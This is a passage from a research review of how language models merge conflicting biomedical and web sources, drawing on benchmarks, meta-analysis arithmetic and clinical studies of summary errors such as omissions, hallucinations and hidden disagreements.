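Some sources seem to conflict only because their studies were done under different conditions. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of conflicting claims from biomedical abstracts, distinguishes 13 respects in which the studies behind two claims can differ. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a conflict apparent if the study conditions explain it and substantive if they don't. In one apparent conflict, oxidized LDL cholesterol increased the release of a protein in muscle cells from human arteries, while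 a study of immune cells suggested the opposite. An answer can report both findings without contradiction if it names the cells, and leaving them out would be a dropped condition. In a substantive conflict, some studies of rats found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, and others found that it inhibits renin.

Search doesn't remove such conflicts, because two studies can be equally relevant to a question and still contradict each other. Javadi and colleagues (2025) found in *When Evidence Contradicts* that contradictions between very similar abstracts made medical answers less consistent and less accurate.

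### Hiding a disagreement and settling one

An answer hides a disagreement if

- the sources support two positions on the user's question that cannot both be right,
- the answer states one of them, and
- nothing in the answer tells the reader that a source supports the other.

An answer can favor one position without hiding the disagreement if it mentions the other position and gives a reason for the choice that the sources support. Suppose a trial of 2,000 people found that drug N shortens colds, and a trial of 90 people found that it prolongs them. An answer that says only "Drug N shortens colds" hides the disagreement. A better answer is "Drug N probably shortens colds, as a trial of 2,000 people found, although a much smaller trial of 90 people found the opposite." Readers can then see why the answer favors the larger trial, and reject the conclusion if they find that reason weak.

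An answer doesn't need to mention every difference between its sources. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" may have had too few patients to detect an effect, so it doesn't contradict a larger trial that found one. An answer that presents every such pair as a controversy makes the opposite error by inventing a disagreement.

### Three trials with different results

In a hypothetical example, three trials compare drug P with placebo. Each reports the difference in systolic blood pressure in mmHg, where a negative number means pressure was lower on the drug. The standard error shows how far chance is likely to shift the result, so a smaller one means a more precise trial.

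| Trial | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Share of weight when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | −6.0 to −2.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3.9 to 3.9 | 17% |
| 3 | +1 | 2 | −2.9 to 4.9 | 17% |

One way to summarize the trials is to count how many found each result. One trial found lower pressure, one found no change and one found slightly higher pressure, so the summary would be "mixed results".

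A meta-analysis, which combines trials statistically, gives more weight to the more precise ones. In inverse-variance pooling, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.25:

pooled effect = [1 × (−4) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1] / 1.5 = −2.5

The standard error of this average is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. The 95% interval runs from about −4.1 to −0.9, which excludes zero, so on this calculation the drug works.

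The calculation assumes that all three trials measured the same underlying effect. Cochran's Q tests this assumption by adding up each trial's squared distance from the average, multiplied by its weight:

Q = 1 × (−1.5)² + 0.25 × (2.5)² + 0.25 × (3.5)² ≈ 6.9

If only chance separated the trials, Q would average 2, the number of trials minus one. I² expresses the excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − 2) / Q ≈ 71%

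Roughly 71% of the variation between the results is beyond what chance would explain, but three trials are too few to estimate this share precisely.

Either summary is misleading on its own. "Mixed results" gives the trials equal weight, though the most precise one found a clear benefit. "Drug P lowers blood pressure by 2.5 mmHg" omits that two of the three trials found no benefit, and the narrow interval adds to the problem because it doesn't allow for real differences between the trials. A random-effects analysis, the kind that the *meta-pipe* software uses, does allow for them. When the spread between trials is estimated with the standard DerSimonian-Laird method, the average becomes about −1.4, with an interval from −4.8 to 2.1, so the drug might have no effect on average.

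A faithful answer would contain a sentence like this:

> Pooling the three trials gives an average fall of about 2.5 mmHg, but their results disagree. The most precise trial found a fall of 4 mmHg, while of the two less precise trials, one found no change and the other found a rise of 1 mmHg.

An answer for a clinician should add that the average is uncertain if the true effect varies between trials. If the reports contain a likely reason for the difference, such as older patients in trial 3, the answer should include it.

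### Shuffled inputs and missing critics

DeYoung and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of whether summarization models weigh sources this way. They used film reviews, where a summary should reflect the share of critics who liked the film, and clinical trials from Cochrane reviews, where it should reflect the pooled result.

Researchers tested the effect of order by shuffling each set of documents up to 100 times and having the models summarize every version. The tone of the film summaries varied with the order of the reviews, which shouldn't matter. For the same set of trials, some models reported a significant effect in some orders and none in others. GPT-4 was more consistent than most.

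To test the effect of balance, they took films with mixed reviews and deleted a growing share of the positive reviews, then of the negative ones. The tone of the summaries changed too little, and often only after a large change in the reviews. GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.90 with the films' official scores when it received all the reviews, but only 0.68 with the remaining reviews when some were missing. If a summary's tone barely changes when many of the reviews on one side are removed, it is a poor guide to how divided the critics are.

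The results for trials are less precise because they rely on a program to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect. Its classification matched the meta-analysis for only 68.6% of the summaries written by human experts.

DeYoung and colleagues also proposed a remedy that works without retraining the model:

1. The model writes five deliberately varied summaries.
2. A classifier estimates the overall finding that each one conveys.
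3. The system keeps a summary that matches the finding expected from the inputs.
4. For trials, it gives no answer if none of the five match.

On film reviews, this raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.88 for PRIMERA, a model built for summarizing several documents, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4. On trials, GPT-4's F1 score rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, and it abstained on 45% of the trial reviews.

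The method set the expected finding by majority vote among the trials. Two of drug P's three trials found no significant effect, so the expected finding would be no significant effect, even though inverse-variance pooling of the trials shows one. Using the pooled result as the target would avoid this mismatch. But a summary with the right overall finding can still leave out the trials that disagree, and the method doesn't check for that.

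### Newer models and published reviews

Later studies compared models' conclusions with those of systematic reviews, in which experts collect and weigh the studies on a question. Polzak and colleagues gave models the studies used in Cochrane reviews, and the best model, DeepSeek V3, matched 62.4% of the reviewers' conclusions. Its accuracy was 92% when every study, read alone, supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did. This can happen when several small trials are each inconclusive but show an effect together. The last two figures depend on DeepSeek V3's own classification of each study, so the gap between them partly reflects how the model interprets single studies.

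In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. The best score was 3.17 out of 5, by Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had to find the abstracts among thousands of others. The score was 3.16 when exactly the right abstracts were supplied, so better search would not have helped.

Systems that run a full meta-analysis can do well when the trials are similar. The pipeline in *LUMEN* (2026) matched the direction of published meta-analyses on all 13 outcomes that allowed a comparison, and it came within 1% of the published effect sizes for a class of heart failure drugs. However, the direction of an effect is easy to match. For example, both ways of pooling the trials of drug P give a negative average, but only one of them rules out zero.

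In the most recent test, *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), four open-weight agents searched the medical literature and answered 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews dated July to October 2026. When the agents could find the review itself, they scored 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. When Gumus hid it and limited the search to earlier publications, they scored 0.32 to 0.57. Some of that drop comes from missed studies and a limit on the number of steps. Gumus also drafted the scoring rules without input from physicians. Even so, the agents were much better at relaying an expert synthesis than at producing one. When they could find the review, their most common fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, and 78% of the answers with this fault were too confident.

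All four studies scored an answer's conclusion more than its account of the disagreement between sources, so an answer could match a review's conclusion and still hide the trials that disagreed with it.

### Models that decline to choose

Zhang, Ma and colleagues come closer to measuring how models handle the conflict. Their November 2026 benchmark has 3,602 questions, each paired with two to four abstracts. The evidence for each question is compatible, apparently conflicting, substantively conflicting or insufficient to answer it. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first had to say which of these four categories applied.

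On average, the models recognized 80.5% of the compatible sets but only about half of the conflicts. They classed 34.9% of the substantive conflicts as merely apparent, wrongly attributing the disagreement to study conditions, and 29.7% of the apparent conflicts as compatible. A model that makes either mistake while writing an answer may not tell the reader about an open disagreement.

For each substantive conflict, reviewers had chosen the conclusion with the stronger evidence, for example by preferring a randomized trial to preliminary findings. The models' written answers matched the reviewers' choice in 4.1% to 33.9% of cases, even when the prompt included the type of conflict and an instruction to pick a side. In 69% of the failures, the model declined to pick a conclusion.

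An answer that only lists both sides fails this test even though it is faithful to its sources, so these low scores don't measure hidden disagreement. Such an answer may still be unhelpful if one side clearly has better evidence. A more relevant figure is the share of answers to substantive conflicts that covered the main evidence and counterevidence, which was about 80% with the ordinary prompt, according to a model judge. That prompt included instructions to report contrary findings and fill in a separate field for limitations, so the figure could be lower for an ordinary chat.

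Telling models to pick a side raised the share of answers that made a justified choice from 6.3% to 17.1%. But fewer answers were fully supported by the abstracts (71.4%, down from 75.2%), and more contradicted themselves, because some models invented reasons for their choice or reversed it when discussing limitations.

The reviewers' choices are also open to dispute. They selected the conclusion that one gene variant increases the risk of colorectal cancer, but Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that it reduces the risk, relying on a meta-analysis among the supplied abstracts. Verdicts that differed from the reviewers' but had a source's support made up 42% of Gemini's failures. The agreement scores therefore understate how often the stronger models' verdicts were justified.

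### The same two pages in a different order

If a model states one position, the order of the documents can influence which one. For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) built 920 test cases from 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each case has two web pages with opposite answers, one of which agrees with the scientific evidence.

This benchmark pairs a correct page with a wrong one that the model should reject, so it bears only indirectly on correct sources that disagree. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they could not mention a conflict. But the benchmark does isolate the effect of order, because it presents the same two pages in both orders. GPT-4o answered 94.5% of the questions correctly when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second. A few smaller models did slightly better with the correct page second.

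Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, repeated the test with six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. All six did better with the correct page first, averaging 82.5% compared with 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Without any pages, the models averaged 82.4%, so adding the conflicting pages lowered the average by 11 points when the correct page came second and made almost no difference when it came first.

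A document's position in the prompt can matter even when the documents agree, but when they disagree, it affects which claim appears in the answer. If this also happens with two correct trials that disagree, a search engine's ranking could determine which result a patient reads.

The models' confidence was a poor warning of conflict. When Han and colleagues started with the incorrect page and put the correct one in front of it, four of the six models became more certain, although their sources now contradicted each other. The researchers therefore devised a score for deciding which questions to answer:

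score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

Here c is the model's confidence, r is a separate predictor's estimate of the risk that the model is confidently wrong, and α sets the balance between them (0.5 in the main tests). The system answers the questions with the highest scores and abstains on the others. When the incorrect page came first and the system was set to answer half the questions, choosing by this score raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points over choosing by confidence alone.

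This result would be hard to copy in a deployed system, because Han and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each arrangement of pages, and in deployment it isn't known whether the incorrect page comes first. When the incorrect page did come first, a predictor trained across arrangements was worse than plain confidence at identifying errors.

### Requiring a section on disagreement

A simpler approach is to require a section on disagreement in the answer. Goel tested this in a prompt ablation. With the default prompt, 93.8% of answers did not mention the conflict. Adding labels for the sources' stances reduced that share only to 91.4%, while requiring the section reduced it to 4.9%.

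The labels had little effect, which suggests that the models' main problem was leaving the conflict out of ordinary answers rather than failing to notice it. They could describe it when the format required a section on it. However, requiring a section makes some mention almost certain, and counting mentions doesn't show whether the descriptions were accurate.

General instructions seem to help much less. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports on 100 contentious topics from web pages that disagreed. They checked each claim in a report against each page separately and calculated the share of claims that some pages supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4-mini, this share was 51.3% with a plain prompt and 50.2% with detailed rules to hedge, attribute information and note conflicts. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

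The two results may not conflict, because the measures differ. Suppose a report on drug P reads, "Trial 1 found a fall in blood pressure, and trial 3 found a rise." If the sentence is split into two claims about the drug, trial 3 contradicts the first and trial 1 contradicts the second. Both can count against the report, even though it discloses the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed rules didn't lower the scores. Goel's measure would credit the same sentence.

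The content of the steps a prompt requires also matters. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a five-step prompt in which one step is to find the sentence that creates a contradiction. Replacing the steps with empty ones of similar length, such as restating the question, did not give the same benefit and may have made answers worse.

Requiring a section on disagreements could also lead a model to invent them, since it has to write something under the heading even when its sources agree. Goel's 4.9% doesn't measure this risk, because it counts conflicts that went unmentioned. Tests in which models had to classify sources provide some indirect evidence. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly reported no conflict in 97.7% of the cases without one, but in only 83.5% of such cases on contentious questions. The eight models in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' study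 mislabeled 19.5% of compatible sets, though some of those labels were "insufficient evidence" rather than a conflict. Both studies let models answer "no conflict", which a compulsory section may not allow.

Suppose that 25 of every 100 questions have conflicting sources, the share in the research that Liu and Roth cite. If Goel's figures held for those questions, a required section would reveal about 22 conflicts that answers would otherwise omit. If models also invented a disagreement for a fifth of the other 75 questions, the section would add 15 false ones. The number of false ones could be much lower, especially if the prompt allowed the model to write that its sources agree. Researchers could measure it by running the same prompt on sources known to agree and counting the disagreements that the answers report.

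## How much of the error comes from merging

A model can hide a disagreement between sources only when it has more than one, but it can make most other errors with a single source. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, for example, broadened the claims of single abstracts. An error in an answer drawn from ten documents may therefore not come from merging them. The model might have made the same error with one document, lost a detail because the prompt was long, or never received the right page.

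### A comparison that isolates merging

Suppose that a researcher tests many questions like "What is the dose of drug B?" under four conditions. The error rates are invented.

| Condition | What the model receives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| S (short) | Leaflet B alone, 500 words | 4% |
| F (filler) | Leaflet B and 4,500 words of neutral text | 6% |
| M (merged) | Leaflet B and nine other correct leaflets, 5,000 words in all | 9% |
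| R (retrieved) | Ten leaflets from a search, 5,000 words in all | 15% |

If E is the error rate, then

merging effect = E(M) − E(F)

The full error rate of the system with search breaks down into four parts:

E(R) = E(S) + [E(F) − E(S)] + [E(M) − E(F)] + [E(R) − E(M)]

In order, these are the effects of the model's habits with any text (4 points), length (2), merging (3) and retrieval (6). Merging therefore accounts for 3 of the 15 points, or a fifth of the errors. Comparing M with S would put the merging effect at 5 points because the difference includes the effect of length, and comparing R with S would put it at 11 because that difference also includes retrieval.

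The comparison is fair only if leaflet B is in the same position in both prompts, the answers are about equally long, and the checker is equally accurate in both conditions. Some questions, such as which of two drugs people take more often or whether two trials disagree, need several sources. For these, the baseline can be one document that contains all the necessary facts, plus filler.

### Length without a second source

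The filler matters because length alone can cause errors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the information for a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with irrelevant text between them. For 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information and question word for word at 30,000 tokens. But its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

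Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space didn't remove the effect, which varied widely between models. With about 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on a mathematics test and 1 point lower on multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 dropped 67.6 points on the same multiple-choice questions, while Gemini gained 6.2 points in mathematics. No filler is neutral for every model, so a careful test of merging would use more than one kind of filler.

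Those problems test reasoning, but models also become less faithful to their sources when prompts are long. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports on 35 open-weight models that answered questions about supplied documents. The lowest fabrication rate of any model nearly tripled, to 3.19%, when the prompt grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, only 5 of 26 models had rates below 10%.

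In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers were more faithful than the models' summaries, by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. Each summary had only one source, so merging cannot explain why the gap grew with length. The effect of length can also be small. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of summaries of several news articles, most models scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower on factual consistency for inputs above 2,500 words than for those below 1,200.

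### More documents at the same length

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, came closest to comparing M with F. Their questions required models to link facts, for example to find the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia passages, two to four of which were needed to answer it. The researchers removed the unneeded passages in stages and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same Wikipedia pages. This kept the total length constant and the necessary facts in similar positions.

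Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, while Qwen2 scored about the same throughout. When the unnecessary documents were random Wikipedia passages, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew. The harm therefore came from documents on related subjects, not from the number of documents itself. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that similar values in a prompt interfere with each other even when the prompt's length stays constant.

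Every version of Levy and colleagues' test included the same necessary passages, so the models always had to combine the same facts. The 5% to 10% drop in scores therefore reflects the difficulty of ignoring related documents, and the drop from combining relevant ones could be larger or smaller. The test also scored short answers by their overlap with the correct one, which doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a conflation, a fabrication or a failure of reasoning.

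Additional material can also help. In *MGAL* (2026), several models answered questions more accurately from multiple paragraphs than from one, perhaps because the paragraphs contained more clues. *MAVIS* (2025) reports that answers to questions about images were up to 8.4% better supported when models received more documents, with the best result at 15 documents. A larger set is more likely to contain the evidence an answer needs, and this gain could hide a loss from merging.

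### Summaries of two to ten documents

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem and colleagues tested five 2024 models on sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents, which were news articles or conversations of about 750 words each. The models had to list what each set contained about one subtopic. A listed point counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the points already annotated in the documents. Up to 45% of listed points were hallucinated for news, and up to 75% for conversations.

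"Hallucinated" has a much broader meaning here than "unfaithful". The researchers examined more than 700 points by hand, and most of the errors they found were generic, redundant or off topic. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors in the main news task, none was a fabrication. Errors could belong to more than one category: 62% added nothing informative, 53% broke the instructions and 22% misrepresented a document, for instance by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. If about 22% of hallucinated points misrepresent a document, a hallucination rate of 20% to 45% means that roughly 4% to 10% of all points do. The figures for conversations are even less certain, because they changed by about 30% depending on how partial matches were counted.

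Between 2 and 10 documents, the error rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If merging were the main cause of these errors, the rate should rise with the number of documents. The prompts also became about five times as long, so the small changes are some evidence against a large effect of either merging or length.

The evidence is weak for two reasons. The study had no single-document condition, so it could not detect a jump in errors between one document and two. Larger sets also contain more annotated points, which gives a vague statement more chances to match one of them. As the sets grew, the summaries covered a smaller share of these points, partly because the models didn't add enough points to match the increase.

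In one variation, Belem and colleagues used the same documents but asked only for points that at least two of them shared, which required more comparison. The hallucination rate rose by 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations. Some of this increase probably comes from the stricter standard, because an accurate point found in only one document now counted as an error.

Later points in a summary were also less accurate than earlier ones, apart from some generic opening remarks. This happened regardless of the number of documents, so it seems to come from writing long lists. It could still distort a test of merging, because answers from ten sources tend to be longer than answers from one and so contain more of these less accurate later points.

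Controlling for answer length can reverse a result. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers had higher faithfulness scores than verbose ones, but after an adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored higher (0.824 versus 0.714).

### Position in the prompt

Models often use material in the middle of a long prompt less accurately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that summaries were often more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in between. The same pattern appeared in two datasets where each input was a single scientific paper and the "documents" were its sections. Position can therefore cause errors even when the model has only one source.

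The researchers measured the effect of order by giving GPT-4o the same documents in different arrangements. With groups of short scientific texts, faithfulness was 67.6% when the most important texts came first, 62.1% when they were in the middle and 68.2% when they came last. With sets of 100 documents, faithfulness was 62.7% when the most important came first and 84.6% when they came last. If the relevant source changes position between conditions in a test of merging, a difference of this size could look like an effect of merging.

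Wan and colleagues also started with one document and added others one at a time, which provides the single-document baseline that *From Single to Multi* lacks, although length again grew with the number of documents. Adding documents had no consistent effect on faithfulness, which fell for the short scientific texts, fell and then recovered for the sections of long papers, and rose for most models with news articles.

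These scores came from MiniCheck, a small model that tests whether a text supports a claim. The researchers gave each sentence its best score against any single document, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two documents could fail because neither supported all of it. In tests against human labels, this method had a balanced accuracy of 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A checker based on GPT-4o reached 64%, but reordering the documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points.

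*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) likewise found that the reliability of such checkers depends on how scattered and overlapping the evidence is. A checker can therefore make merging appear to cause errors when it doesn't. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong whether there is one source or ten, and the checker catches all of them. If it also rejects 2% of the correct claims with one source and 6% with ten, the measured error rates are 6.9% and 10.7%, a difference due entirely to the checker.

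### Complete systems

When a system searches for its own documents, retrieval can account for much of the error. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) assessed the steps separately, using 80,482 judgments by 18 medical experts. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 medical questions with and without retrieved passages. The study used 1,924 facts that adequate answers had to contain.

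The 16 passages retrieved for each question contained only 40.7% of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions none of the passages was relevant. Fewer than half of the passages the models cited were relevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68% to 62%.

Even when the system had retrieved the evidence for a fact and GPT-4o had cited it, the answer omitted the fact 33% of the time. Without any documents, GPT-4o omitted 36% of the same facts, so the 33% rate doesn't show a large loss in the writing step. The passages slightly improved these parts of the answers.

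For facts whose evidence was in the prompt but not cited by GPT-4o, the share that appeared in its answers fell from 63.2% without retrieval to 58.8% with retrieval. Other passages in the prompt may have led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have included. However, the model is unlikely to cite evidence for a fact it leaves out, so some of the fall comes from grouping the facts by citation.

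Some of the factual errors involved only one passage. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used this dose but did not examine its safety.

Results for a newer model also suggest that retrieval causes more errors than merging. On clinical case questions from the journal JAMA, adding retrieved passages lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5 points. When Kim and colleagues improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, the loss shrank to 1 point. The model still had to combine several passages, so most of the original loss came from which passages it received. However, the test only measured whether the model chose the right answer, and a model can do that while misreporting a source.

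Google's AI Overviews provide evidence from everyday use. The 11.0% of claims that failed the audit by Xu and colleagues, or about one in nine, fall into three groups:

- No cited page mentioned the fact in 7.0% of claims.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7% of claims. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the pages described a flyby.
- The cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4% of claims. One overview dated a film to 2024, although one of its sources gave 2023.

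The unmentioned facts are poor evidence of merging errors. The researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check because the pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

The other two groups, which make up 4.1% of all claims, are more likely to include synthesis errors. But a model can also contradict a page because it misread that page alone, and a conflation can be counted as an unmentioned fact if the cited pages don't cover that point for the drug in the answer. The true share of errors from merging could therefore be higher or lower than 4.1%.

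An overview may not depend on the pages it cites. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Google's model may write mainly from its training data, or the system may look for matching citations afterwards. In either case, an unsupported claim would not show that the model had merged its sources badly. Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval to tell these explanations apart.

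### Faithfulness leaderboards

Leaderboards cover newer models than most of these experiments, but they generally test one text at a time. FACTS Grounding measures whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2025) published results for its second version in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these scores:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
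| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall FACTS score but did worse on grounding than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a more capable model is not always more faithful to its sources. The scores apply to whole answers, so one unsupported statement can fail a long answer that is otherwise correct. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean 26% of claims are false. Developers have released several generations of models since these tests.

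Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard on which models summarize articles from an unpublished collection. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes the company's methods, reports that specialized detectors and model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. Small differences between models on such leaderboards may therefore mean little. A leaderboard could measure the error from merging by having models summarize the same articles singly and in groups, with filler to equalize the length.

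### The share that merging explains

| Evidence | Equal length | Single-source baseline | Measures faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only short-answer accuracy |
| *From Single to Multi* | No | No | Partly, along with relevance |
| Wan and colleagues, changing the order | Yes | No | Yes, with a weak checker |
| Wan and colleagues, adding documents | No | Yes | Yes, with a weak checker |
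| Kim and colleagues | No | No, the baseline has no documents | Partly, through factuality and omissions |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies combines all three features, so nobody can yet calculate what share of errors comes from merging. The evidence suggests that merging causes a minority of the errors these studies count, because many are off-topic points or result from poor retrieval, and adding documents doesn't consistently raise the error rate. This judgment applies mostly to older models, and the share could be larger in systems that retrieve well.

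The share of errors that comes from merging also differs by type of error. Hidden disagreement comes almost entirely from merging, except when a single document reports both positions. Conflation needs a second drug, dose or group of patients, which usually comes from another source but may appear in the same leaflet. Dropped conditions and raised certainty are common even with one source, so merging accounts only for any increase above the single-source rate. Researchers have not measured that increase.

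The missing experiment could be done, but it would need a large sample because the effect may be small. If the error rate were 6% with one source and filler and 9% with all the sources, researchers would need about 1,200 independent answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions in both conditions would usually reduce that number. People would also have to check a sample of answers from each condition to make sure the automatic checker wasn't producing the difference.

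## What clinical studies have found

Unlike most laboratory tests, clinical studies include an expert's judgment of what an error could do to a patient. They rarely separate errors caused by merging from other errors, because many give the model one note at a time, but a few cover whole patient records.

The error rates that clinical studies report are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

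### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to write clinical notes, each from the transcript of one mock primary care consultation. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

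| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Rated major | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

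In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) seem to have found far more errors. They gave GPT-4, also in its June 2023 version, one doctor's note from each of 100 real emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed every summary and found hallucinations in 42%, omissions of relevant information in 47% and statements that contradicted the note in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5.

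Much of the gap between 1.47% and 42% comes from the unit, since the first figure counts sentences and the second counts whole summaries. The notes from the mock consultations had about 29 sentences each. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The real share was probably lower, because the errors clustered. One of the 18 experiments produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. There, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Compared with a design without the extraction step, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 in 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to 47. An extra step between source and answer can therefore add many errors, even when it is meant to make the answer more precise.

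The 42% is also higher than it would be in practice. The hospital had redacted the notes to protect privacy, and in 15 of its 48 hallucinations GPT-4 filled in the redacted words. Many others were standard advice about follow-up or when to return, which often suited the patient but did not appear in the note. When Williams and colleagues excluded both types of hallucination, the share of summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%.

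### Summaries of several notes

Doctors often need a summary of a patient record that many colleagues have written over months or years. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that merges several notes about a patient into a summary. The tool is part of Epic's hospital records software and used the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Ten physicians in San Diego tried it on recent patient records in August and September 2024 and commented in writing on 147 summaries.

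The comments included 71 instances of praise. Physicians reported missing information 46 times and confusing information 20 times, but invented or erroneous information only 5 times. The physicians wrote down what they noticed, and nobody checked every summary against the notes, so these counts are not error rates.

Some of the missing information had never reached the model. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output, and 27 comments were about this limit. One physician wrote that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. In other cases, the model had received the information but left it out. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes mentioned it.

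Another summary misstated the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. According to the physician's comment, a cardiology note called the stenosis severe, but the summary called it moderate. The paper's discussion section describes the opposite change, from moderate to severe, but the comment is more direct evidence. Understating the severity could delay treatment, while overstating it could lead to treatment the patient doesn't need.

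Kahl and colleagues class this error as a hallucination, but it may have been a conflation. The same comment mentions earlier heart scans that a doctor had reviewed in a progress note. If one of them showed moderate stenosis, the model could have reported an old finding as the current one. The published comment doesn't include the scans' results, so this is a guess.

### Compared with doctors' own summaries

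Doctors also make mistakes when they summarize records, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without theirs. The largest direct comparison here is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* by Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026). A later version of Epic's software used GPT-4o to summarize the notes from 292 stays at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians compared these summaries with the ones the patients' physicians had written, without knowing which was which, and two clinicians rated each pair.

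| | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Trusted by both raters | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Rejected by both raters | 3.1% | 0% |

The total scores were the same only because conciseness counted as much as correctness. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, so the model's gained points for brevity but lost points for omissions. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Nine of these lacked the management plan and five lacked medication details.

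The raters reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the full patient records. If a summary gave a plausible dose from an earlier date, a rater could see that it differed from the physician's version but could not check which was right. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without the full records too. The ratings are therefore a realistic measure of trust but weak evidence that the summaries contained no conflations.

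Other comparisons also favor doctors on omissions or safety:

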